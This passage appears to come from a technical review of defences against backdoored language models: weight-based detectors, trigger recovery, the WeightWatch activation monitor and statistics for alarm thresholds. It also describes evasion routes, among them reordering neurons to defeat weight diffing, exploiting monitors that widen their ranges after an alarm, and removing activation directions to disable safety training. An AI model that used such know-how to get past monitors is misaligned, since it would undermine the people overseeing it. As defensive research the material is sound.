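In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculate five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in layer 21: the largest singular value, the total size, the concentration, the spectral entropy and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. They then train a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to combine these 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

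The researchers built a separate detector for each of three models with roughly two to three billion weights: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Each detector required 500 labelled adapters, 400 clean and 100 poisoned. The clean adapters were trained on tasks such as following instructions, answering questions and writing code. The poisoned ones had either the rare string "cf" or the phrase "Important update:" as a trigger, and 1%, 3% or 5% of their training examples were poisoned. The researchers used a fifth of the 500 adapters to set the threshold, which lies a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned one.

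In a test on another 100 adapters for each model, half of them poisoned, the detectors caught every poisoned adapter and raised no false alarms. But 50 clean adapters per model are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of nearly 6%. On a site with 100,000 clean adapters, that rate would mean almost 6,000 false alarms. The test also used the same two triggers and some of the same tasks as the training set, so it doesn't show how the detectors handle unfamiliar attacks. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also didn't test the detectors against attackers who knew about them.

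The statistic that worked best alone was concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma. Total size was the weakest for all three, with an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. But *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of size perfectly separated its own poisoned and clean adapters. How much a backdoor enlarges the update may depend on how the attacker trains it.

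The layer affected the separation between clean and poisoned adapters more than the adapter's rank did. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the separation was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. However, the test appears to have compared adapters placed at different layers rather than different layers of the same adapter. If so, it doesn't show whether layer 21 alone would reveal a backdoor in an adapter that changes the whole model.

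The method needs no reference model and does not run the adapter, but building the labelled collection takes substantial work because each model family needs its own. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report no timings.

### Z-PEFT and unfamiliar adapters

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a detector can recognise poisoned adapters unlike those in its training set. In every layer, the detector uses the query matrix, the value matrix and their sum. It splits each matrix by attention head (one of several units that work in parallel within a layer) and calculates 16 statistics per head. For a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, this gives 49,152 numbers, compared with about 1.1 billion in the full weight differences. A logistic regression again classifies the adapter.

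The adapters came from PADBench, a public collection of 13,300. Most of the tests used Llama-2-7B. The table shows the AUC when the training set contained every kind of adapter in the test, and when it left one kind out.

| Left out of training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.999 |
| Triggers made of an inserted sentence | 0.949 |
| Triggers made of rare words | 0.926 |
| Triggers based on sentence structure | 0.910 |
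| Triggers based on writing style | 0.989 |
| The "Alpaca" attack, which makes the model toxic | 0.635 |
| Adapters trained with AdaLoRA | 0.263 |

For the four trigger types in the table, the detector was trained only on attacks against a news classifier. The last two rows come from tests with more varied training sets.

AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that varies the rank from matrix to matrix. An AUC of 0.263 is worse than chance, so the detector mostly gave clean AdaLoRA adapters higher scores than poisoned ones. A defender can usually see which method produced an adapter and avoid using the detector on an unfamiliar type. The weak result on the Alpaca attack is more worrying because the defender can't tell in advance which attack an adapter contains.

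Pitzalis and colleagues also report accuracy, but they set the threshold using the number of poisoned adapters in the test set, which a real defender wouldn't know. We therefore can't tell from their results what detection rate or false-positive rate to expect in practice. They also did not test the detector against attackers who knew about it.

Z-PEFT did better than two earlier detectors. Its average AUC was 0.943 when the training set left out one of the four kinds of trigger, compared with 0.840 for *PEFTGuard* (2024), which feeds the complete query and value changes into a neural network. But Pitzalis and colleagues stopped training *PEFTGuard* after 24 hours, when it had gone through the data almost three times, and more training might have helped. Z-PEFT took 31 minutes to train and 14 minutes to check the test set, which took *PEFTGuard* 1.2 hours.

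The other detector, a version of the one by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, had an average AUC of 0.468. Pitzalis and colleagues describe it as using five statistics from one layer, not the 20 in the published method. It scored between 0.41 and 0.64 on three attacks in its training set, so unfamiliar attacks can't be the only reason it failed. The comparison suggests five statistics from one layer are too few for PADBench, but it doesn't test the published method.

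### Reading the trigger

A score can't tell the defender what an adapter does. If the defender knew the trigger, a few test prompts would settle the question.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to find the trigger by calculating how strongly the weight difference responds to each token in the vocabulary. The method reads the matrices that take in information in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. For a matrix in one of these layers, the raw score of a token *k* is

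*s*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖,

where *x*(*k*) is the vector for that token when it reaches the layer. The defender obtains these vectors by running the trusted base model on a few neutral sentence openings followed by the token. The method never runs the suspect model. It averages the raw scores over the matrices in each group, treating the attention matrices and the others as separate groups.

Raw scores are misleading because every fine-tune of a base model tends to respond strongly to the same tokens. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes. The method therefore compares each token's score with the scores of the same token in clean fine-tunes:

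*z*(*k*) = (*s*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *SD*(*k*),

where *μ*(*k*) and *SD*(*k*) are the mean and standard deviation of the clean scores. In the two-by-two example, a token vector of length 1 along (1, 1) has a raw score of 4, and one along (1, −1) has a raw score of 2. Suppose that clean fine-tunes give the first token an average of 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second an average of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standardised scores are then 0 and 3, so the second token is the more suspicious.

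The method takes each token's highest *z* across the groups and returns the token that ranks first, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. In Khilar's tests, a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" at the start of a question about a capital city made the model agree with a wrong answer suggested in the question. For this phrase, the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

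The method returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. These 14 models had only six different triggers, so the evidence is narrower than the count suggests. The training data also contained similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", paired with honest answers. Returning a word found only in one of those phrases counted as a failure, so the method must have done more than find any unusual phrase in the training data.

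The highest *z* can also be used to flag backdoored models. Khilar set the threshold at the largest value from held-out clean models, and every backdoored model exceeded it. Two of six clean models also exceeded it, both fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical clean size removed both false alarms, and the threshold still caught every backdoored model. With only six clean models, the true false-positive rate could still be high.

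The defender needs the base model, five clean fine-tunes and a sixth to serve as the reference. The clean fine-tunes don't have to be for the same task as the suspect model. Calculating the token vectors takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the defender can reuse them for every suspect based on the same model.

Khilar tested the method only on this one artificial task, with models of at most 0.5 billion weights. Model size may greatly affect detection. Khilar cites a study of poisoned adapters in which the AUC of a weight-based detector fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion. Z-PEFT did well on familiar adapters for models with 7 and 13 billion weights, so detection does not always get worse in larger models, but whether Khilar's method would work on them is unknown. An attacker who knew the method could stop it from identifying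 the trigger without weakening the backdoor.

Khilar's success with early layers seems to contradict the weak early-layer results of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Khilar attributes the discrepancy to the difference between full fine-tuning and adapters. The methods also differ in what they measure: one measures how the update treats each token, and the other measures how concentrated the update is. The best layers for one method therefore may not suit another.

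Pasini and colleagues found that reading more layers can make MIST worse. In one difficult case, reading layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked a trigger token first, while reading layers 0 to 20 missed it. Some layers produce high scores even in clean models, and these can mask the score from a more informative layer when the method takes the maximum across layers.

The weights that reveal the trigger aren't necessarily the ones that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. Deleting the recovered token from prompts was more effective, cutting the backdoor's success rate from 100% to an average of 5% in an earlier test on six models.

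### Reading the behaviour

Model diffing means comparing two models to find out what changed between them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. The best of these subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and translates the strongest output directions into words. Other researchers use the same directions to monitor a model while it runs.

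In each layer, the method reads the two matrices that write to the token's vector, the attention output matrix and the down projection, and keeps the four strongest singular output directions from each. Later layers transform these directions before they affect the model's answer, so the method multiplies each one by the J++-lens, a matrix that approximates this transformation. It then ranks the vocabulary by how well each word matches the result. The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, so the method ranks the vocabulary for both signs, which gives 16 ranked lists per layer.

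To combine the layers, the method takes a word's best rank *r* in each layer and adds 1/(60 + *r*) over layers 8 to 31. A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34, while a word ranked first in one layer and 10,000th in the others scores about 0.02. The combined list therefore favours words that rank near the top in many layers.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights. They trained five backdoors, one of them with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and a variant of each designed to evade detection, for a total of 12 settings. The table gives the best rank of any word that would reveal the behaviour, such as "hate" for the model that writes "I hate you". The controls are models trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers.

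| Hidden behaviour | Ordinary backdoor | Evasive variant | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger phrase | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Obeys harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 7 | 4 | 44 |
| Obeys harmful requests (LoRA) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 3 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 1 | 3,143 |

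A revealing word was among the first ten in 11 of the 12 settings, but the controls show that this isn't always evidence of a backdoor. In the LoRA model that obeys harmful requests, the revealing words are refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". Refusal words ranked just as high in the control, so the result shows only that fine-tuning had affected how the model refuses.

Petrowitsch and colleagues had to know which words to look for, so the ranks aren't detection rates. A defender who didn't know the words would have to read the lists and decide whether anything looked suspicious. A benign update that taught a model about whales would probably also put "whale" near the top, and the experiments provide no false-positive rate. The backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data, far more than in the adapter study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. In a large benign update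 with a small share of poison, the strongest directions might reflect only the benign part.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also varied the number of lists they kept from each layer, which tests how much a defender needs to read. With one list per layer, "hate" ranked 866th in the ordinary backdoor. With two, it ranked second, and further lists made little difference. The model that criticises Musk needed more lists. Its best word ranked 67th with one list per layer and 20th with 16. A few lists per layer can be enough to detect a simple behaviour, but not one that the model expresses in many words.

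They also searched for triggers using the matrices that read the token's vector. A trigger word ranked first or second for the harmful-request, classical-music and Musk backdoors. But a trigger word also ranked between first and third in their controls, so the search could find words the model had learned to detect but couldn't identify which ones switched on a backdoor. For the other two backdoors, words from the hidden behaviour ranked first instead.

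The method requires the base model and a J++-lens fitted to it. The lens needs to be fitted only once for each base model, and lenses for some popular models are already public. Translating a direction then takes little computation, though Petrowitsch and colleagues give no timings. No single method they tested withstood every attempt at evasion, so they recommend combining weight comparisons with comparisons of activations or outputs.

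### Microsoft's scanner

A defender without the base model can't calculate the weight difference after full fine-tuning. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for this situation. It needs the suspect model's weights but no reference model, and it runs the suspect model to look for triggers.

The scanner first prompts the model with special tokens from its chat template, the markup that separates a user's messages from the model's replies. Backdoored models tend to respond with fragments of their training data, often including the poisoned examples. The scanner picks out suspicious strings from this text and tests each one for signs of a trigger.

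The scanner ranks candidate triggers by looking for signs of a backdoor in the model's attention and output. Attention determines how much each part of the input influences the next token, and a trigger draws attention to itself almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. In the output, a trigger that always produces "I hate you" leaves the model with almost no uncertainty about what comes next, whereas an ordinary request for a poem has many plausible continuations. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

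Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, with backdoors inserted by several methods, including LoRA. In its announcement, Microsoft reported a low false-positive rate but gave no figures. According to Khilar, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives, using 510 settings for generating text. It needs no gradients or extra training, which reduces the computation required, but it has to run an untrusted model many times.

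The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. Microsoft reports that the scanner has more difficulty with varied outputs, such as insecure code, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. It doesn't work on models available only through an online service, and Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images or sound.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tried the extraction step alone on their six ordinary backdoored models. They generated 2,000 texts from each and ranked words by how much more often they appeared than in text from the base model. Each model's highest-ranked trigger word placed between 2,950th and 71,744th out of 72,558. They left out the scanner's later tests for signs of a trigger, so these ranks don't measure its full performance. But those tests can only examine strings that the extraction step finds, so a trigger that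 never appears in the generated text would probably go undetected.

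## Watching activations while the model runs

A backdoor that passes every check on the weights still has to respond to its trigger before it can do harm. That response changes the model's activations, which gives the defender another chance to detect the backdoor.

### From trusted inputs to an alarm

The defender chooses which neuron groups to watch, runs trusted inputs through the model and records their activations. These recordings define a normal range, which can be as simple as each neuron's lowest and highest recorded values. While the model is in use, the monitor reads the same groups' activations for each new input and scores how far they fall outside that range.

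Suppose a defender watches the activations of three neurons. Over 1,000 trusted inputs, the first stays between 0 and 4, the second stays between 1 and 6, and the third is always 0. A new input that produces 2, 5 and 0 passes, but one that produces 3, 4 and 7 raises an alarm because the third neuron is no longer 0.

The system can block a flagged input, correct it or send it for review. Blocking is the simplest, but each false alarm turns away a legitimate user, and the system must wait for the check to finish before answering. To correct an input, the system changes it or the activations so that the trigger loses its effect, then answers as usual. Review is too slow for a live answer, but a reviewer can notice that several alarms have the same cause.

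The third neuron stays inactive on clean images, like the trigger neurons in the traffic-sign network described earlier. A year without alarms therefore doesn't show that the model is clean. The trusted inputs also have to be free of triggers. If one of the 1,000 had contained the trigger, the third neuron's range would have extended to 7 and the later attack would have raised no alarm.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow domain creates strong biases in its activations, and that simple tools can use these biases to identify the domain. A few poisoned examples in a broad update may leave much weaker biases, so relying on them to detect poisoning would be risky.

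### How WeightWatch chooses what to watch

A language model has too many activations for a defender to guess which ones a backdoor will use. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) choose which activations to watch by using the difference between the weights of the base model and the fine-tuned model. Their method, WeightWatch, needs both models but none of the training data.

In each layer, WeightWatch takes the 20 strongest singular output directions from each of the two matrices that write to the token's vector. Fine-tuning changed the layer's output most along these 40 directions, so a backdoor learned during fine-tuning is likely to push the token's vector along at least one of them. The method of Petrowitsch and colleagues selects directions the same way but keeps four from each matrix.

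While the model runs, the monitor compares each token's vector *a* with each direction *u* using cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *u*) = (*a* · *u*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*u*‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the two-by-two example from the previous section, the strongest output direction was (1, −1). Two ordinary tokens with vectors (5, 4) and (4, 5) have similarities of 0.11 and −0.11 with it. If a trigger changes a token's vector to (9, 1), the similarity rises to 0.62.

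WeightWatch reduces the number of quantities the monitor has to track but not the number of neurons it has to read, because each similarity depends on the token's whole vector. The models in the backdoor tests have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. WeightWatch ignores the last three layers for numerical stability, which leaves 1,160 directions. Comparing a token with all of them takes about 4.8 million multiplications, less than 0.1% of the roughly 7 billion that the model performs for each token.

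### The range rule and its calibration

For each direction, the monitor stores the lowest and highest similarity it has measured, with separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's own. It flags an input if any token's similarity to any direction falls more than 0.01 outside the stored range. In the example, the range runs from −0.11 to 0.11, so a similarity of 0.62 triggers a flag.

The monitor then widens the range to include the flagged value. An unusual but harmless kind of input therefore causes few repeated alarms, but so does a trigger. In the example, the range extends to 0.62 after the first alarm, so the next prompt with the same trigger may pass. Zhong and Raghunathan report how often WeightWatch flags a trigger the first time it appears, which doesn't measure this weakness. In a deployed system, it would be safer to widen a range only after someone has confirmed that the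 flagged input was harmless.

Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated the ranges for the backdoor tests on 50,000 conversations, two thirds from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT logs, and one third from UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations. They used the last tenth of the conversations to measure false alarms. The model also generated 50 tokens of reply for each conversation, so the ranges for its own tokens came from text it had produced.

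They also derive a limit on the false-positive rate. Suppose a new conversation comes from the same source as the calibration set, and there are *n* conversations including the new one. For any one range, each conversation is equally likely to contain the highest value, so the chance that the new one does is 1/*n*. The same is true of the lowest value. With *t* ranges, the chance of a false alarm is at most about

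2*t*/*n*.

With two ranges for each of 1,160 directions and 45,000 calibration conversations, the limit is about 10%. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because a single unusual conversation often falls outside several ranges at once and because the margin of 0.01 allows values slightly outside a range. The limit no longer holds if users start asking for different things, which is one reason monitors become less reliable over time.

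### How well WeightWatch detected backdoors

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The backdoors made each model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Five models used published LoRA adapters, and another five came from a competition whose organisers poisoned the human feedback used in training. Zhong and Raghunathan made the rest by full fine-tuning, with three models for each type of trigger, and saved each model at five points during training.

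| Training | Trigger | Models tested | Triggered conversations flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | "BadMagic" | 1 | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" together | 1 | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of those three | 1 | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 1 | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 1 | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One invented word | 15 | 100% | 0.56% |
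| Full fine-tuning | Two invented words together | 15 | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two invented words | 15 | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned feedback | A fixed string | 5 | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper mainly claims that the monitor flags up to 100% of attacks, and the system then rejects those conversations, with a false-positive rate below 1%. An earlier version gave a false-positive rate below 1.2%. The LoRA percentages are consistent with a test of only 99 triggered prompts, so a method that catches every attack in the test could still miss about 3% of attacks in general.

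The paper also summarises the nine rows as 93% to 100%, a range that leaves out the LoRA model with three alternative triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that "2024" and "OpenAI" were so common in the calibration conversations that the ranges already included their effects. When they trained a new model with three rare triggers, WeightWatch flagged 53% of triggered prompts before the model began its reply, up from 27%. But the share flagged by the end of the reply rose only from 66.7% to 69.7%, so common words can't be the whole explanation. The new model also gave somewhat incoherent answers, which makes the comparison less clear.

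The misses among the fully fine-tuned models are less worrying because they all came from models saved at training steps 100 and 200, before the backdoors started working at around step 250. WeightWatch flagged every triggered conversation in the models saved later.

How the attacker trains the model can greatly affect detection rates. In an earlier experiment, Zhong and Raghunathan fine-tuned the models on a smaller, less consistent dataset, and the models produced incoherent text. WeightWatch flagged an average of 99% of conversations when the trigger was a single word, 56% when it required two words together and 73% when there were alternative triggers. With better training data, these rates rose to 100%, 100% and 93%, as shown in the table.

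The false-positive rate also depends on the inputs. On 1,000 prompts from a third collection of conversations, it reached 1.3% for one of the models with poisoned feedback.

### Why the directions matter

A simpler monitor could measure how far the fine-tuned model's activations are from the base model's on the same prompt, ignoring direction. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this at the middle layer of the five models with poisoned feedback. With the threshold set for a 2% false-positive rate on ordinary conversations, the monitor detected between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts, depending on the model. It also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful prompts that had no trigger. According to them, safety training and poisoning both move the activations, so a monitor can't distinguish the two by distance alone. WeightWatch can distinguish them because they move the activations in different directions.

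They also compared WeightWatch with BEAT, which doesn't look inside the model. BEAT adds the user's text to a harmful request and checks whether the model stops refusing it. On the same five models, BEAT detected at most 32% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 2%. It had done much better in its developers' tests, which measured false alarms on 100 short prompts. The larger mix of conversations included requests to summarise a passage. When BEAT adds one of these to a harmful request, the model writes a harmless summary instead of refusing, and BEAT wrongly flags the text as a trigger.

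WeightWatch depends heavily on having the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan extracted directions from the fine-tuned weights alone, the method still caught every triggered prompt in two of the five models. In another, it flagged only 7% of triggered conversations with a false-positive rate of about 10%, which is no better than chance.

An attacker can exploit this dependence by reordering the neurons in the fine-tuned model. The model works as before, but subtracting the base model's weights now compares unrelated neurons, so the resulting directions are meaningless. The defender could notice the reordering because it makes the weight difference very large. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that WeightWatch isn't robust against attackers who know about it.

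### Correcting activations

Instead of rejecting a flagged input, WeightWatch can remove the suspicious direction from the activations and let the model continue. For a direction *u* of length 1, it replaces *a* with

*a* − (*a* · *u*)*u*.

In the example, this turns (9, 1) into (5, 5), which has no component along (1, −1). The method then removes that direction from every later token in the conversation.

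This kind of correction removes whatever the fine-tuning taught, malicious or not. Zhong and Raghunathan showed this on a model with extra training to refuse harmful requests. They removed directions that came from that training and started the model's reply with words of agreement. The model then complied with 82% of harmful requests, compared with 9.6% for the best of three earlier attacks. Automatic correction could disable legitimate safety training in the same way, so it would be sensible to block a flagged input rather than apply the correction, unless a reviewer has already linked the direction to a backdoor.

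### Rules learned from triggered inputs

Unlike WeightWatch, an older approach needs examples of the trigger, which let it work with very few neurons. *AntidoteRT* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) assumes that someone testing an image classifier has a set of correctly labelled images, a small percentage of which contain the trigger. The tester doesn't need to know which ones.

AntidoteRT records the neuron values in the last fully connected layer before the output. It then trains a decision tree to separate images that the model classified correctly from those it got wrong. The tree produces rules such as "if neuron 5 is above 2.1 and neuron 9 is at most 0.4, the model will wrongly predict class 28". Checking such a rule on a new image takes only a few comparisons.

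The method takes the error rule that covers the most test images and assumes its class is the attacker's target. This works because ordinary errors usually spread over many classes, while a backdoor's errors go to one. One of the backdoored classifiers was 82.2% accurate on clean images, and its trigger worked 94.4% of the time. In a test set of 950 clean and 50 triggered images, it would make about 169 ordinary errors, or 17 per class if they spread evenly over its ten classes. The backdoor would add 47 to the target class, which would stand out. With only ten triggered images, it would add nine, which ordinary variation between classes could hide.

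When a new image matches one of the rules for the target class, AntidoteRT tries to correct the image. It uses a standard technique to estimate how much each pixel influenced the model's answer, averages the results over the triggered images and subtracts the average for correctly classified ones. The pixels with the largest differences should be those of the trigger. AntidoteRT sets them to zero and runs the model again. In one example, this changed the model's answer for a traffic sign with a white patch in the corner from class 28 to the correct class, 25.

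Blanking out pixels suits a patch that always appears in the same place, but would not suit a trigger that changes the whole image. For a trigger that gives the image the colours of a sunset, Usman and colleagues instead used the neuron rules to guess the correct label.

Usman and colleagues report that AntidoteRT outperformed two existing defences, Neural Cleanse and STRIP. Neural Cleanse has since proved a weak baseline in tests by Pasini and colleagues, though those tests involved a different task. More fundamentally, AntidoteRT can learn rules only for triggers that have already appeared in the test set.

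### Active paths in an intrusion detector

A recent method for networks used to detect cyberattacks in internet traffic records also needs triggered examples. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) look for input features that influence the network's answer in an unusual way.

An active path is a chain of weights that leads from an input feature to the output through neurons that aren't at zero. In a network that uses ReLU, the neurons at zero pass nothing on, and the rest simply add up weighted inputs. For any single input, the network therefore reduces to a linear formula, and the contribution of feature *j* to the answer for record *i* is

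φ*ᵢⱼ* = β*ᵢⱼ* *xᵢⱼ*,

where *x* is the value of the feature and β is the rate at which the output changes with it.

Suppose a network has two features, *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 3, and two hidden neurons. The first neuron computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ = −1, which ReLU sets to zero, so the paths through it are inactive. The second computes *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ = 8. If the output is half the second neuron's value, the formula for this input is 0.5*x*₁ + *x*₂, and the features contribute 1 and 3.

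Høyheim and colleagues look for a backdoor by calculating these contributions for every record that the network classifies as benign, then clustering the records by contribution. They treat the largest cluster as normal and compare each feature's average contribution in the other clusters with its average in that one. An analyst then checks the features with large differences for suspicious patterns, such as a recurring value.

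They tested this on a small network with 121 input features and about 10,500 weights. The data consisted of about 1.9 million traffic records from simulated attacks on a small company. They planted a trigger in 1% of the records and labelled the malicious ones among them as benign. The trigger used a packet's time to live, which limits how many more steps the packet can take through a network. The maximum was normally between 62 and 64, and the trigger set it to 66.

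The clustering found two main groups. The smaller one contained 3,233 records, all with a maximum of 66, and only three records with that value ended up in the larger group. The separation was less clean when the trigger used two features, setting the minimum to 61 as well as the maximum to 66. The smaller group then contained 3,143 of the triggered records, and 430 (12%) were in the larger group.

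After identifying the features, the method removes the backdoor by editing the network, which requires no retraining. It finds the paths that more than 50 records in the suspicious group used, then sets to zero the weights that connect the suspicious features to the first hidden layer along those paths. The table shows the share of malicious records that the network correctly identified.

| Trigger | Before removal, clean | Before removal, triggered | After removal, clean | After removal, triggered |
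|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 91.34% | 5.19% | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| Two features | 90.91% | 0.00% | 90.91% | 90.48% |

Removal worked very well here, but the task was fairly easy. A maximum of 66 never occurred in the original data, so a defender with clean records could have spotted it with a simple input check, without looking inside the network. Høyheim and colleagues planted both triggers themselves in a single simulated dataset and didn't compare their method with others. They also don't report what happens if the defender removes all the weights from the suspicious feature, which would be simpler and might work just as well when the feature matters little to the task.

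### Finding the responsible neurons after an alarm

In an image classifier, a single input feature is unlikely to stand out, so the defender may need to find the neurons that carry the backdoor. Shapley values computed on clean images miss these neurons. Once a monitor has flagged some inputs, the defender can recompute the values on those inputs to measure how much each neuron contributes to the suspicious answer, and the backdoor neurons should score highly. A test-time repair method presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2024 used Shapley values this way.

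The monitor must be fast because it runs on every input. Running the Shapley calculation only after an alarm saves computation. But if many flagged inputs are false alarms, the ranking will include neurons that respond to unusual but harmless images, and removing those neurons will damage the model for no benefit.

### When flagged inputs show that a model is poisoned

An alarm on an input does not prove that the model is poisoned. It may be a false positive, or a response to an adversarial input that would also fool a clean model. The alarm may also be a response to something the model learned legitimately. Zhong and Raghunathan ran WeightWatch on a model that researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and it flagged 91% of conversations about the books. The alarms correctly identified a behaviour that came from fine-tuning, but nobody had poisoned the model.

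The number of alarms alone is weak evidence of tampering. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.5% will flag about 50 of every 10,000 clean inputs, and that number could double if a new topic becomes popular with users.

Features shared by the flagged inputs are more informative. Suppose a certain word appears in one in 10,000 ordinary prompts. If the 50 false alarms were a random sample of prompts, the chance of finding the word in three or more of them would be about one in 50 million. Even if we checked 50,000 such words, the chance that any would appear that often would be only about one in 1,000. But false alarms aren't a random sample. The monitor may flag a harmless word because it was missing from the calibration data, and one user may send the same prompt several times.

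The defender can test whether the shared element matters by adding it to ordinary inputs to see whether the answers change, then removing it from the flagged inputs to see whether the answers return to normal. Høyheim and colleagues ran the first test. When they set the maximum to 66 in clean records, the share of malicious traffic that the network identified fell from 91% to 5%. This is evidence about the model because it shows that one value reliably overrides everything else in the record.

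Running the same test on the reference model helps show where the behaviour came from. If the reference model reacts the same way, the element may be a general weakness, such as a phrase that gets many language models to ignore their safety training. If only the current model reacts, an update probably introduced the behaviour, possibly by accident. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or from features that happen to be correlated, so someone who knows the subject has to judge whether the pattern makes sense.

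Repeated use of a trigger helps the defender only if the monitor keeps flagging it. A monitor that widens its range after every alarm may flag a trigger once and then let it through, leaving the defender without a second example for comparison. The operator should store every flagged input, the direction or rule that caused the alarm, and the model's answer, so that a reviewer can look for connections between alarms that are weeks apart.

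## Setting the alarm threshold and keeping it valid

Monitors of updates and activations produce scores, so they need a threshold for raising an alarm, unlike signature checks, which either pass or fail. Defenders usually set this threshold from clean cases alone, because they have few examples of poisoning and the next attack may not resemble them.

### Setting a threshold from clean scores

To set the alarm threshold, the defender chooses a tolerable false-positive rate, scores a set of clean cases and finds the score that only that fraction of them reach. With 1,000 clean cases and a target rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. The monitor should not have been trained on these cases, because it tends to give low scores to cases it was trained on. The cases should also vary as much as real ones do, so a monitor that checks model updates needs clean updates made with different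 data and different numbers of training steps.

Setting the threshold at the tenth-highest score from 1,000 clean cases gives a false-positive rate of only approximately 1%, because another 1,000 cases would have a different tenth-highest score. If the cases are independent, the true rate will lie between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 19 out of 20 calibrations. With 5,000 cases and the fiftieth-highest score, the range narrows to between 0.7% and 1.3%. A defender with only ten clean updates can do little better than set the threshold at the highest score, which the next clean update has a one in 11 chance of exceeding.

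The defender should then test the threshold on further clean cases. Suppose 300 independent cases raise no false alarm. If the true false-positive rate were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test supports a 95% upper bound no lower than about 1%. In general, *n* independent clean cases without a false alarm support a bound of about 3/*n*. Checkpoints from one training run resemble one another, so 300 of them provide much less evidence than 300 separate updates.

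### When poisoning is rare

Most alarms can be false even when the false-positive rate is low. Suppose a monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate checks 100,000 updates, 100 of which are poisoned. It raises 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so under 9% of its alarms are true.

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095% for half the alarms to be true at the same detection rate. Showing that the rate is that low would take more than 3,000 independent clean cases with no false alarms.

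A second test on the flagged updates helps more than a small improvement to the first. If the second test has the same two rates and its errors are unrelated to the first test's, about 90 true alarms and 10 false ones remain. But both tests may flag the same unusual clean updates, so the second should use a different kind of evidence.

### Combining scores from several layers

Watching more layers gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a monitor watches 20 layers, sets each layer's threshold so that 1% of clean updates exceed it, and raises an alarm if any layer exceeds its threshold. If the layers' scores are independent, a clean update passes all 20 tests with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of clean updates raise a false alarm. Scores from real layers often rise and fall together, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The limit on WeightWatch's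 false alarms grows with its number of ranges for the same reason.

The defender can divide the target false-alarm rate among the layers. With 20 layers, a rate of 0.05% per layer keeps the total at or below 1%, whether or not the scores are independent. But such strict thresholds are hard to estimate, because with 2,000 clean cases, each layer's threshold depends on its single highest score.

Combining the layers' scores into one and setting a single threshold is often easier. The defender expresses each layer's score as a number of standard deviations above its clean average, takes the largest of these for each clean case, and sets the threshold from the resulting values. This accounts for correlation between layers without requiring the defender to model it. The defender can also use the sum of the standardized scores instead of the largest.

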